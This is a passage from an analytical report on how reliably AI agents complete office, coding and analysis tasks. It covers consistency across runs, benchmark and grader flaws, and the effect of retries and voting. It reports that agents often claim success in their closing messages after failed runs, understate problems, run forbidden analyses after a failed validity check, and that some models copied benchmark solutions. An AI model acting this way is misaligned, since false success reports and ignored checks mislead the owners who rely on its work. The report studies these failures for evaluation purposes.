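Luna gained much less from longer reasoning. At its maximum reasoning effort, it made more queries but found only about 3 percent more of the causes. Running it as an agent, instead of giving it all the evidence in a single prompt, raised the share of cases solved at least once by 10 to 11 points. But about as many cases as before were solved on some attempts and not others.

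### How both findings can be true

The different formulas do not fully explain the disagreement. By Princeton's formula, Luna's outcome consistency would be about 0.70 and Sol's about 0.93, so Sol would still look much more consistent. After one successful run, a second run would succeed about 83 percent of the time for Luna and 97 percent for Sol.

Luna resembles GPT-5.5 in the Princeton study. Luna's average success is 69 percent and its outcome consistency is about 0.70, compared with 71 percent and 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Sol continues the pattern of the best agents on Princeton's tracker, which average about 80 percent and are more consistent than GPT-5.5. The two studies seem to cover different stages of the same progression. A weak agent fails most tasks every time, which counts as consistent. As it improves, it gets mixed results on more tasks, so its consistency falls. Its consistency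 rises again once it solves most tasks every time.

Princeton's trend covers all three stages, so losses in the middle stage offset gains in the last. Bi and colleagues compared two models in the last stage, where gains are largest. They also compared a cheap model with a stronger one rather than an old model with its successor, so their result doesn't measure progress over time.

The tasks also differ in how much changes between runs. A diagnosis ends in one answer drawn from data that stays the same. GAIA's questions send agents to live websites, which change, and τ-bench has a simulated customer whose replies vary. An agent's consistency could therefore improve faster on diagnosis than on tasks whose conditions change. Processing real invoices falls in between, because each invoice stays fixed once it arrives but next month's will be different.

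Other evidence suggests that stronger models are more consistent on tasks they can do. On ShellBench, the stronger models were generally more likely to repeat a success, and extra training on the Thinkingbox tasks mostly raised the Qwen model's pass^k.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Rabanser and colleagues make. On the few benchmarks where both can be calculated, agents' ability to repeat a success has improved about as fast as average success, and sometimes faster. Agents have improved only modestly at coping with reworded requests and, on open-ended questions, at telling their successes from their failures. An owner can keep the wording of a monthly request the same by reusing the text, but has no such remedy for an agent that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

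## Where do agents fail, and do they notice?

When a strong agent fails, it usually picks suitable tools, finishes normally and leaves a mistake in the records. Toloka collected thousands of such failures by running 18 models, the newest from spring 2026, on about 1,000 office tasks in simulated companies, such as an airline, a logistics firm and a bank's personnel desk. A program compared the final database with an expert's answer, field by field. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, succeeded in all five runs on 52 percent of the tasks.

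Toloka builds such tests for AI companies, so it has an interest in finding failures. Some of the expert answers are also doubtful, because on 187 tasks at least 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the expert's. Without those tasks, the leading models' scores rise by 12 to 14 points. The field-by-field records are still useful, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show what went wrong.

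### Rules that agents read and misapply

Even in failed runs, agents correctly filled in about 93 percent of the mechanical fields, such as amounts, quantities and reference numbers, but only about 77 percent of the fields that depend on company policy, such as a case's priority or whether to escalate it. For the same model and task, runs in which the agent looked up the policy succeeded about 9 percentage points more often. But when an agent looked up the policy and still failed, 62 percent of its errors were in policy-dependent fields.

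In one task, a guest complained that a rental advertised with three bedrooms had only two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund in all five runs and wrote nearly identical notes. It recorded the refund as full, the expected answer, in three runs and as partial in the other two.

Mistakes like this tend to recur in the same form. Toloka looked at tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes solved but failed at least twice. In about three-quarters of these cases, every failed run had the same wrong value in the same field. New versions of a model reliably solved 16 to 49 percent of the tasks that the old version sometimes solved, but only 1 to 7 percent of the tasks that it always failed.

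Models from competing companies also often made the same mistakes. When two of them failed the same task, they had at least one wrong value in common 74 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for unrelated tasks. This overlap is probably exaggerated, because if the expert's answer to a task is wrong, every model that gets the task right appears to make the same error.

### Unclear requests and changing plans

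An agent can also fail because the request has more than one reasonable interpretation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this explanation against two others, randomness in execution and variation in the agent's plans. They changed one factor at a time on OSWorld's desktop tasks and measured pass^3.

To remove randomness, the researchers ran three open-weight models at temperature zero, using software that prevents the rounding differences caused by other customers' requests. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a small Qwen model. When each agent also had to follow a fixed plan written before its first run, Qwen's score recovered to 21.9 percent, but UI-TARS-1.5's dropped to 16.9 percent. All three models still solved some tasks in only some of their runs.

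To reduce ambiguity, the researchers used a language model to rewrite each instruction to spell out what the grading program would check, and corrected some of the rewrites by hand. In a separate test, they let an agent that had failed try again up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. They also gave agents the clarified instructions and a plan to follow, based on earlier successes and failures, then refined the plan after another round of runs.

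| Pass^3 on OSWorld | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

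Clearer instructions helped all three models, though they helped Kimi only slightly. Part of the gain may come from telling agents what the grader would accept, which isn't always what a user would have meant. Feedback after a failure helped more, but it requires someone who knows that the run failed and why. An owner who leaves an agent unattended can clarify the request in advance but can't give this feedback.

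Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less consistent. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often works by writing code, and their tool for reviewing earlier runs struggled to detect what that code did. The tool also had a record of which runs had succeeded, which an agent's owner often doesn't have.

Yagubyan found that vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", had a similar effect. Across his 1,140 runs, the order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.79 for vague requests and 0.89 for clear ones. The details the agents passed to those tools had similarities of 0.52 and 0.72.

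When two runs of a task differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60 percent of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests that an owner could catch most unusual runs by comparing the first two tool calls with those of a known good run. However, even the tasks he classed as hard needed only about three calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of the run, and the result is weak evidence about a job with 200 steps.

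The similarity of an agent's tool sequences also only weakly predicts whether the agent is right. The correlation between similarity and the share of correct runs was 0.32, so similarity accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in correctness.

### What an answer leaves out

Some requirements appear only in a calendar or an old email because the user assumes they are obvious. In one ShellBench task, agents had to keep a child's school pickup covered from 3:45 to 4:10 pm, with a backup arranged in time. If they couldn't, the user was not to take a work call. Koc and colleagues report that 422 of 531 submissions (79.5 percent) failed this criterion, about twice as many as failed any other safety criterion in the tasks chosen for public release.

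An answer that never mentioned the pickup also failed, so this result doesn't mean that four in five agents planned to leave a child waiting. According to the researchers, silence counts as failure on six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks. The omission would do little harm to a parent who remembers the pickup, but it would matter much more if the agent also accepted the work call on the parent's behalf.

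Agents met individual safety criteria 94.0 percent of the time, but just ten criteria accounted for 39 percent of all safety failures. An agent's average safety record is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will do a particular task.

Agents can also overlook a requirement in the request. The restaurant task explicitly asked for the files behind the budget and timing decision. In eight of nine attempts in Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it didn't name them. This happened in only one of nine attempts in OpenClaw. The model and the request were the same, so the harness probably affected whether the agent followed this instruction.

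### Old records and duplicate payments

An agent's wrong recommendations are more serious than its omissions. In a ShellBench task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions (40.3 percent) recommended paying a charge twice, gave an inflated or incorrect invoice total, or included June charges in the payment for May. An agent that left these points out would not have failed this criterion. The figure combines results from all 12 models, some of them weak, so the best agents may have done better. Still, the task is very close to the work that the firm with 40 suppliers wants to hand over.

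Outdated files caused many other failures. In another task, rows from an obsolete data export appeared to fill gaps in the current one, so an agent trying to complete the table had a reason to use them. In a travel task, agents had to reject a saved train page from an earlier trip and give up a nonrefundable seat if keeping it meant missing a pickup. About a third of submissions failed that criterion, though some failed because they didn't mention the subject.

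Koc and colleagues measured the overall effect by rescoring the runs without the criteria on outdated information. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 rose from 62.5 to 70.8 percent. The 12 models gained between 6 and 14 points, and the weaker ones generally gained more. A firm can prevent some of these failures by archiving old files before it starts the agent, which is easier than making the agent better at recognising old files.

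### Reworded requests and failing tools

Changes in wording can cause failures even when the meaning stays the same. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now far behind the leading models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task was run twice in each condition, for 1,280 runs in total.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 percent with the original requests to 88.1 percent after extensive rewording, or from about 155 to 141 of 160 runs. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0 to 88.8 percent. Gupta also added irrelevant details and had users correct themselves partway through, so wording alone may not explain the drops. However, the Princeton tests on newer models also found that rewording did more harm than technical faults.

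Gupta then made the tools fail in different ways, with 80 runs for each type of fault. Agents failed in one run when tools timed out, in two when tools returned incomplete data, and in five when tools refused requests because the agent had sent too many. He reports that agents tended to abandon the task after these refusals, known as rate limits, instead of waiting and trying again. He concludes that rate limits do the most damage, which is plausible but rests on a difference of only a few runs.

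Agents recovered from faults less often in a more elaborate harness that made them reflect on their mistakes and revise their approach (35 of 52 faults) than in a simpler one (38 of 47). Faults also did more harm when combined with reworded requests, which together lowered Gemini's success rate to 84.0 percent.

Tool faults seem to be a minor cause of failure in newer models. Toloka compared runs of the same task and found that runs with a failed tool call succeeded almost as often as runs without one. The difference was at most about six points for any model.

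### Losing track

An agent can also lose track of where it is in a task. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weakest models in Toloka's tests, got stuck repeating itself in 64 percent of its failures, while the GPT and Claude Opus models rarely did.

Task length didn't explain which tasks were hard. The tasks that no model solved reliably took about nine turns, as did those that most models solved. But nine turns is short compared with a month's bookkeeping, and agents lose track in longer work. For example, some MD5 runs skipped several rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 set out to correct a bill date but never did.

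### Carrying on after a failed check

Claude had found its mistake but did not act on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents carry on after their own work gives them a warning. It used 97 tasks from industrial quality control, a field with explicit rules about when an analysis is valid.

In a typical task, a factory wants to know whether a machine can make parts within the required limits. The agent first has to test the gauge that measures the parts. If more than 30 percent of the measured variation comes from the gauge, calculations based on those measurements are worthless. The agent then has to check whether the machine's output is stable over time. It can calculate a capability index, which measures how comfortably the parts fit within the limits, only if the output is stable. If it isn't, the agent should look for the cause instead.

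The researchers built 40 decision points, each in two matching versions. The data in one version justified going ahead, while the data in the other required the agent to stop or change course. An agent that always stopped would therefore do as badly as one that never stopped.

In their first attempts, 13 models made the right choice on average 92 percent of the time when they should have gone ahead, but only 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. No model exceeded 25 percent on the latter. In 174 of the 548 errors, the agent had recorded the correct result of the failed check before it ran the forbidden analysis.

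Agents did worst on the 18 tasks that required a different analysis. In 234 first attempts, they completed the correct analysis six times and calculated the invalid capability index 216 times. Each agent tried each task three times, and 11 of the 13 agents got none of the tasks right all three times (a pass^3 of zero). The best agent got two tasks right all three times.

This scoring is strict, because an agent fails as soon as it runs a forbidden calculation, even if it doesn't use the result in its report. To find out how often the reports were wrong, Peng and colleagues asked certified quality-control experts to review a sample. Of 32 runs that had taken the wrong route, 17 produced reports that relied on invalid results. In the other 15, the agent withheld the result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. Adjusted to represent all the tasks, the sample suggests that reports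 relied on invalid results in 47 percent of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31 to 61 percent.

The standard instructions didn't include that stopping could count as finishing the job, so agents may have treated continuing as required. When the researchers added this permission, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 percent on decisions to stop or change course, but fell from 82 to 67 percent on decisions to go ahead. The other 12 models stayed below 50 percent on decisions to stop or change course.

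In a follow-up with two models on 32 tasks, the researchers instead stated the statistical rules in the instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose by 25 points to 44 percent, with almost no effect on its other decisions. Astra became much too cautious, and its accuracy on decisions to go ahead fell by 42 points. An instruction that makes one model safer can therefore make another too cautious, so an owner has to test it both on cases where the agent should go ahead and on cases where it should stop.

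Agents did far better on a smaller set of genetics tasks with a detailed protocol. Three OpenAI models made the right choice in 62 of 72 cases that required them to stop. When the researchers gave only the numerical limits and left out what a failed check implied, correct decisions on one type of check fell from four of six to none. These results suggest that the low industrial scores depend partly on how the instructions are written, but the two sets of tasks differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the protocol helped.

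The firm's procedure for reconciling accounts should therefore specify what the agent does when a check fails. The instruction "Compare the ledger with the bank statement" lets the agent continue despite a $400 difference. A better version would also tell the agent to stop if the difference exceeds a set amount and refer it to the bookkeeper.

### What "done" tells an owner

People who run an agent unattended often learn how a run went only from the agent's closing message. Toloka found that GPT models claimed success in this message in about 12 percent of their failed runs, while models from most other companies did so in 28 to 45 percent of theirs.

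The GPT models reported success less often after failed runs, but also less often after successful ones. For 16 of the 18 models, the rate of reported success differed by less than five percentage points between successful and failed runs, so a message saying the task is done is almost no evidence that the work is right.

Doubtful answer keys can't explain this. If a third of the recorded failures were really successes, the measured gap would be a third smaller than the true one, so a measured gap of five points would mean a true gap of about 7.5. However, the count may miss messages that imply success without stating it. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 falsely reported success in both of the accounting runs that Shi and colleagues described, and the experts who reviewed the quality-control reports often found confident conclusions based on invalid results.

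Agents took about the same number of turns on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, so the length of a run didn't indicate failure either. More than 90 percent of failures by the GPT and Claude Opus models were silent, meaning the run ended normally but left the wrong data in the system. Software that checks for crashes and endless loops would miss nearly all of these models' failures.

When agents misjudged how serious a case was, they usually understated it. On fields meant to alert a person to a problem, 74 percent of errors were in this direction. When agents failed a requirement to notify a customer, they had sent nothing 86 percent of the time. Toloka suggests that training models to be helpful and reassuring makes them less likely to raise problems, but it didn't test this. The choice of tasks may also contribute, because when a case needs a warning, an agent can fail to give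 one but can't raise a false alarm.

Claude models gave up or passed the task to a person in 6 to 8 percent of their failures, compared with 1 percent or less for GPT models. Giving up was mostly the right choice, because on average only about 8 percent of the other models could reliably solve the tasks they gave up on. But the Claude models still carried on to a wrong result in more than nine out of ten failures.

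Asking an agent how confident it is may be a better way to spot failures than reading its closing message. In the Princeton tests, this helped with GPT-5.5 but hardly at all with Gemini 3.5 Flash. An owner would have to compare an agent's confidence ratings with checked results before using the ratings to decide which runs to review.

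## Can benchmarks detect 95 percent reliability?

An owner who compares an agent's results with the right answers needs enough results to draw a conclusion. Suppose the firm wants to know whether its agent gets one supplier's account right at least 95 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds exactly 95 percent of the time has a 5.1 percent chance of 58 successes in a row and a 4.9 percent chance of 59. It therefore takes 59 successes without a failure to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least 95 percent. (The two 95s are unrelated. The confidence level means that an agent below the threshold would pass this test less than one time in 20.)

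As Bjarnason and colleagues note, most papers report only one run per task, and even studies of consistency often stop at three to eight runs. The table shows how little we can conclude when an agent succeeds in every one of so few runs.

| Successes in a row on one task | True success rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

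Eight successes in eight runs could come from an agent that fails the task three times in ten.

The 59-run test also rejects many good agents, because it allows no failures. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent fails it 45 percent of the time. A longer test can allow some failures at the same confidence level: one in 93 runs, or two in 124. The 99 percent agent passes the 124-run version 87 percent of the time. Real invoices accumulate too slowly for any of these tests. One supplier's account comes up 12 times a year, so 59 results would take almost five years, and the firm would probably have replaced the model by then.

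### Runs, tasks and scenarios

Benchmarks make up for the shortage of runs by pooling results over many tasks. If an agent succeeds on 59 different tasks, picked at random from the work it will do and attempted once each, the same arithmetic supports an average success rate of at least 95 percent on that work. But this result doesn't show that the agent is 95 percent reliable on any particular task. An agent that always succeeds on 98 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest would pass this test 30 percent of the time.

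Milletarì and Kundu set out what pooling can establish in a framework with three levels. A scenario is a business area with its own tools and starting data, such as retail or banking support. Each scenario contains tasks, and the agent runs each task several times. For M tasks with N runs each, the uncertainty of the average success rate is:

variance = (V + W/N) / M

V measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the W part, while adding more tasks shrinks both.

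Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks, whose success rates they drew at random between 0 and 100 percent. With 20 runs of each task, the average was 48 percent. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points, almost three times as large. The smaller figure would be correct for 400 different tasks run once each. Even with unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks, an error of about 6.5 points would remain, because another 20 tasks could be easier or harder.

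This matters less if the owner cares only about the tasks tested. The firm has only these 40 suppliers, so enough runs would give a precise average for them, but that average would be a much less certain guide to a 41st. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of industries, where a few scenarios represent all kinds of business. Extra training raised the Qwen model's success rate on the Thinkingbox tasks by 14.5 points in banking support but only 3.9 points in retail. A firm in an industry outside the five tested couldn't have confidently predicted its own gain from these results.

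Results for single tasks remain uncertain even with 20 runs each. The success rate changed on 97 of the 104 banking tasks, but only 46 of the changes were large enough to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. If an agent succeeds in all 20 runs, the standard formula gives an error of zero, which could mislead an owner into thinking the true rate is exactly 100 percent.

### Small gains that may be luck

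An agent's score can also vary between passes over the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found differences of up to 6 percentage points between passes. In one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. A gain of two or three points in a single pass may therefore be due to chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through a benchmark are needed to compare two agents fairly. With typical variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points requires about nine passes for each agent, and a gain of 1 point requires 36. The agents they tested averaged between about 16 and 64 percent. Scores near 95 percent vary less because few tasks have uncertain outcomes, so fewer passes are needed. By the same method, telling a 95 percent agent from a 96 percent one on 500 tasks would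 take up to about 15 passes each.

A stable average doesn't show that an agent is consistent, either. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The agent solved between 17.3 and 18.7 percent of the tasks in each run, but 32.7 percent at least once across the six, so it often solved different tasks from one run to the next.

### Tasks that reject correct work

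Running a benchmark more times doesn't correct grading errors. If the grader rejects correct work on 5 percent of tasks, a perfect agent scores 95 percent, and an agent that is right 95 percent of the time scores about 90. Such a benchmark couldn't show that an agent is more than 95 percent reliable, and METR's 95 percent horizon would be impossible to measure reliably for the same reason.

Several well-known benchmarks have had faults in far more than 5 percent of their tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If agents always failed these 24 tasks, none could score above 52 percent. Four of the 13 agents listed scored higher, up to 58.8 percent, so they must have passed some of the faulty tasks. An agent that passes a task with a wrong answer key may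 have done the task incorrectly.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those tasks, or about 82. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

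Those 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. The best model at the time scored 80.9 percent, so faulty tasks could account for most of its failures. But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning included a requirement that was missing from the task but appeared in the software's release notes. OpenAI found that the training data of every leading model it tested included some of the tasks or solutions. This exposure can raise a model's score, while faulty tests can lower it.

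OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, after a review by AI agents, a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken. Software engineers put the number at 249. If those 249 tasks had been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been 65.9 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken.

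Lenient tests explain some of these passes. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose incomplete testing as the main fault, meaning that an unfinished fix could pass. Copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

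The share of impossible tasks is disputed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts it at 15 to 24 percent. By that estimate, a perfect agent that neither copied nor remembered solutions would score between 76 and 85 percent. A score of 80 percent could therefore come from near-perfect work or from a mix of good, unfinished and copied fixes.

A correct result can come from careless work. *AgentLens* (2026) examined runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classified 10.7 percent of the successful ones as "lucky passes", such as runs where the agent repeatedly broke and repaired the same code or never verified its fix. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across models. Two models with the same score could therefore differ in how likely they are to succeed on a slightly different task, although *AgentLens* didn't test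 this directly.

### When the grader is a language model

Software tests work well for grading code, but everyday requests often have many acceptable answers. ShellBench therefore uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to grade 90 of its 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the model's grades. The model's grades matched theirs on 250 of 278 decisions, or 89.9 percent.

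The ShellBench grader's failing verdicts were less trustworthy than its passing ones. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails. These samples are small, but they suggest some of ShellBench's reported failures are grading errors.

A run must meet every criterion to pass, so the grader's errors on single criteria add up. The median task has between seven and eight criteria. If the grader wrongly rejected 2 percent of the criteria a run had met, a perfect run on a task with eight criteria would pass only 85 percent of the time. A perfect agent would score at least 95 percent on such tasks only if the grader wrongly rejected fewer than about one in 150 criteria. In the human check, the grader rejected 16 of the 202 criteria that people had passed, or 8 percent. This probably overstates the rate across the benchmark,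 because the sample contained an unusually large share of failed safety criteria. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole runs, so the error in the overall scores is unknown.

A language model can also give different verdicts on the same work. When Koc and colleagues had a model grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. With a sample that small, the true share of submissions with mixed verdicts could be from about 6 to 30 percent.

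Random grading errors can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent does a task correctly every time, but the grader accepts correct work only 95 percent of the time, at random. The agent's pass^8 would be 66 percent instead of 100, and its outcome consistency on the Princeton measure would be 0.81 instead of 1. An agent that always fails can look inconsistent too. If the grader accepts bad work 5 percent of the time, the agent has a 34 percent chance of at least one recorded success in eight runs.

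τ-bench avoids this problem because its grader is a program, which gives the same verdict each time. A program's mistakes are also the same each time, however, so an agent that does a wrongly graded task correctly will appear to fail it on every run.

GPT-6 Astra's results were mixed in about 26 percent of ShellBench's settings, and some of that inconsistency must come from the grader. Researchers could measure how much by grading every submission several times and comparing the disagreement between verdicts on one submission with the disagreement between runs. Taking the majority verdict would also remove much of the random error, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

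### Strictness or error in the dinner task

Some disputed failures come from the grading criteria. In ShellBench's dinner task, the success rate is 98.3 percent for choosing the restaurant, 91.0 percent for meeting every criterion except naming the source files, and 28.6 percent for meeting all of them.

The requirement reflects the user's request for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". An agent that names no files has ignored part of that request, so it is fair to count that as a failure.

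The case against an agent is weaker if it names most of the decisive files. The request doesn't specify which files were decisive, but the hidden criterion requires five: a group chat, a calendar entry, a list of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. Mentioning the booked restaurant and time doesn't count as citing the confirmation. In one failed run that Koc and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the five. A reasonable person might consider three enough, and OpenAI's auditors counted a hidden requirement as a fault in the task when nobody could reasonably infer it.

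The low pass rate is therefore mostly due to a strict criterion, with some error where the criterion requires more than the request did. The share due to each depends on how many of the 331 runs that failed only on sources named some files and how many named none. The grader seems to have applied the rule as written, so a more accurate grader wouldn't settle the question. An owner would learn more from separate scores for the choice and the sources than from a single verdict. Someone choosing a restaurant could then ignore the sources, while an auditor could require them.

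This choice affects many tasks, because 77 of the 100 have criteria about sources. Removing those criteria raises GPT-6 Astra's average from 62.5 to 70.5 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 35.4 to 51.7 percent. Strictness about sources therefore explains only 8 of the 32.5 points between Astra and 95 percent, but it widens the gap between the two models from 18.8 to 27.1 points.

### What a test for 95 percent would need

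Certifying an agent would take fewer runs than ShellBench used, but they would all have to be on one combination of model and harness at one effort level. A test with 100 tasks and 124 runs of each would take 12,400 runs, less than a quarter of ShellBench's total. At ShellBench's average prices, that would cost about $13,600 with GPT-6 Astra or $2,400 with GPT-6.1 Sol. ShellBench spread its runs over 59 combinations, so each got only nine runs per task, three at each effort level. The result of a concentrated test would apply only to the configuration tested. An agent just below 95 percent on every task would also pass the test on about five of the 100 tasks by luck, so an owner would need to retest any task where a failure would do serious harm.

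Accurate grading is harder to get. At $5 of a person's time per run, checking all 12,400 runs would cost $62,000. An automated grader would be cheaper, but its errors would have to be much rarer than the failures it is meant to detect. People would also have to check its grades on whole runs, as Koc and colleagues suggest, and confirm that correct work can pass every task. If fewer than 1 percent of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent could score at least 99 percent. The tasks would have to be new, so that no model could have memorized the answers, and similar to the work the agent will do.

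A firm can meet some of these conditions with its own records. It could give the agent last year's 480 reconciliations, without access to the finished books, and compare the results. If no more than 15 were wrong, the firm could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the agent's average on this kind of work is at least 95 percent. It would know less about each supplier, since 12 successes out of 12 show only that the rate is at least 78 percent, at the same confidence. The finished books also contain the clerk's mistakes. If 3 percent of them are wrong, a perfect agent would be marked wrong about 14 times, just under the limit of 15.

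## How are agents deployed when they fall short of the threshold?

Most organisations that use agents do so without proof of 95 percent reliability, and rely on software and people to catch the agents' mistakes. The system can therefore be more reliable than the model alone. The gain depends on whether the system can detect a failure and whether a second attempt is likely to go better than the first.

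### A check and one retry

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of runs, and a program checks each result before it takes effect. If the result is wrong, the harness restores the starting state and runs the agent once more. If the check is perfect and the two runs are independent, both fail only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the success rate rises to 96 percent with an average of 1.2 runs per task. The remaining failures do little harm, because the check has identified them and a person can take over.

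Now suppose the check misses half of all failures. Out of 100 tasks, 80 succeed on the first run, ten fail unnoticed, and ten are run again. Of those ten, eight succeed, one fails unnoticed, and one goes to a person. The success rate is 88 percent, and 11 tasks fail unnoticed. Even unlimited retries would raise the success rate only to 89 percent. To reach 95 percent with one retry, the check would have to catch about 94 percent of failures.

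Retries don't help an agent that always fails the same tasks. If it fails 20 tasks out of 100, a perfect check sends all 20 to a person, however many times the agent tries. With a faulty check, retries do harm, because each one is another chance for the check to miss a wrong result. If the check misses half of the wrong results at random, ten errors pass on the first run and another five on the second.

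| Out of 100 tasks | Right | Wrong and unnoticed | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Perfect check, one independent retry | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Check misses half, one independent retry | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| Perfect check, same tasks always fail | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Check misses half, one retry, same tasks always fail | 80 | 15 | 5 |

Retries help real agents less than they would if the outcome of each attempt were independent. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of single runs on ShellBench, so two independent retries with a perfect check would have raised its success rate to about 95 percent. Its measured pass@3, the share of tasks passed at least once in three runs, was 75.1 percent.

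Good automatic checks are also hardest to write for the mistakes that agents make most often. A program can easily verify amounts and reference numbers, but in Toloka's office tests agents made far more mistakes in fields that depend on company policy.

### Votes and saved progress

An owner who has no way to check an agent's answers can run it several times and take the most common answer. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right 90 percent of the time and the majority of five 94 percent. These figures assume that all the wrong answers are the same. If they differ, the right answer is the most common one more often. Five runs do slightly worse than a perfect check with one retry and cost about four times as much.

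A better rule is to keep running the agent until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. With a required lead of three, the agent that is right 80 percent of the time produces a correct winning answer 98.5 percent of the time, using just under five runs on average. This is more accurate than a majority of five with about the same number of runs, because the rule stops early on clear cases and uses the saved runs on close ones.

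Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If an agent answers a question correctly only 40 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the same rule picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time. Toloka found this kind of repeated error in office work, where an agent that failed a task more than once usually put the same wrong value in the same field. The vote also has to take place before the agent acts on any answer, because otherwise three runs could pay the same supplier three times.

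Long jobs gain most from early checks. If one supplier's reconciliation has ten parts and the agent gets each right 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds 60 percent of the time. A perfect check at the end, with one retry of the entire job, raises this to 84 percent and requires an average of 14 parts' worth of work. If the system instead checks each part, saves a copy of the work when the part is right, and returns to that copy after a failure, one retry per part raises success to 97.5 percent and requires only about 10.5 parts' worth of work.

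Programmers call such a copy a checkpoint. It has to include the accounts as well as the text the agent has read and written. Otherwise the agent will resume with a history from before the mistake, while the wrong entry stays in the accounts.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) pushes the use of small steps and voting close to its limit. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, and almost never with many more. The researchers, most of them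 at the company Cognizant, used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the next call. No prompt included the full history, so confused reasoning from earlier calls could not build up there.

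For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, the chance of completing s moves with a required lead of k is:

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With one error per 1,000 answers, roughly the measured rate, a system without voting would have practically no chance of a perfect solution. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9 percent.

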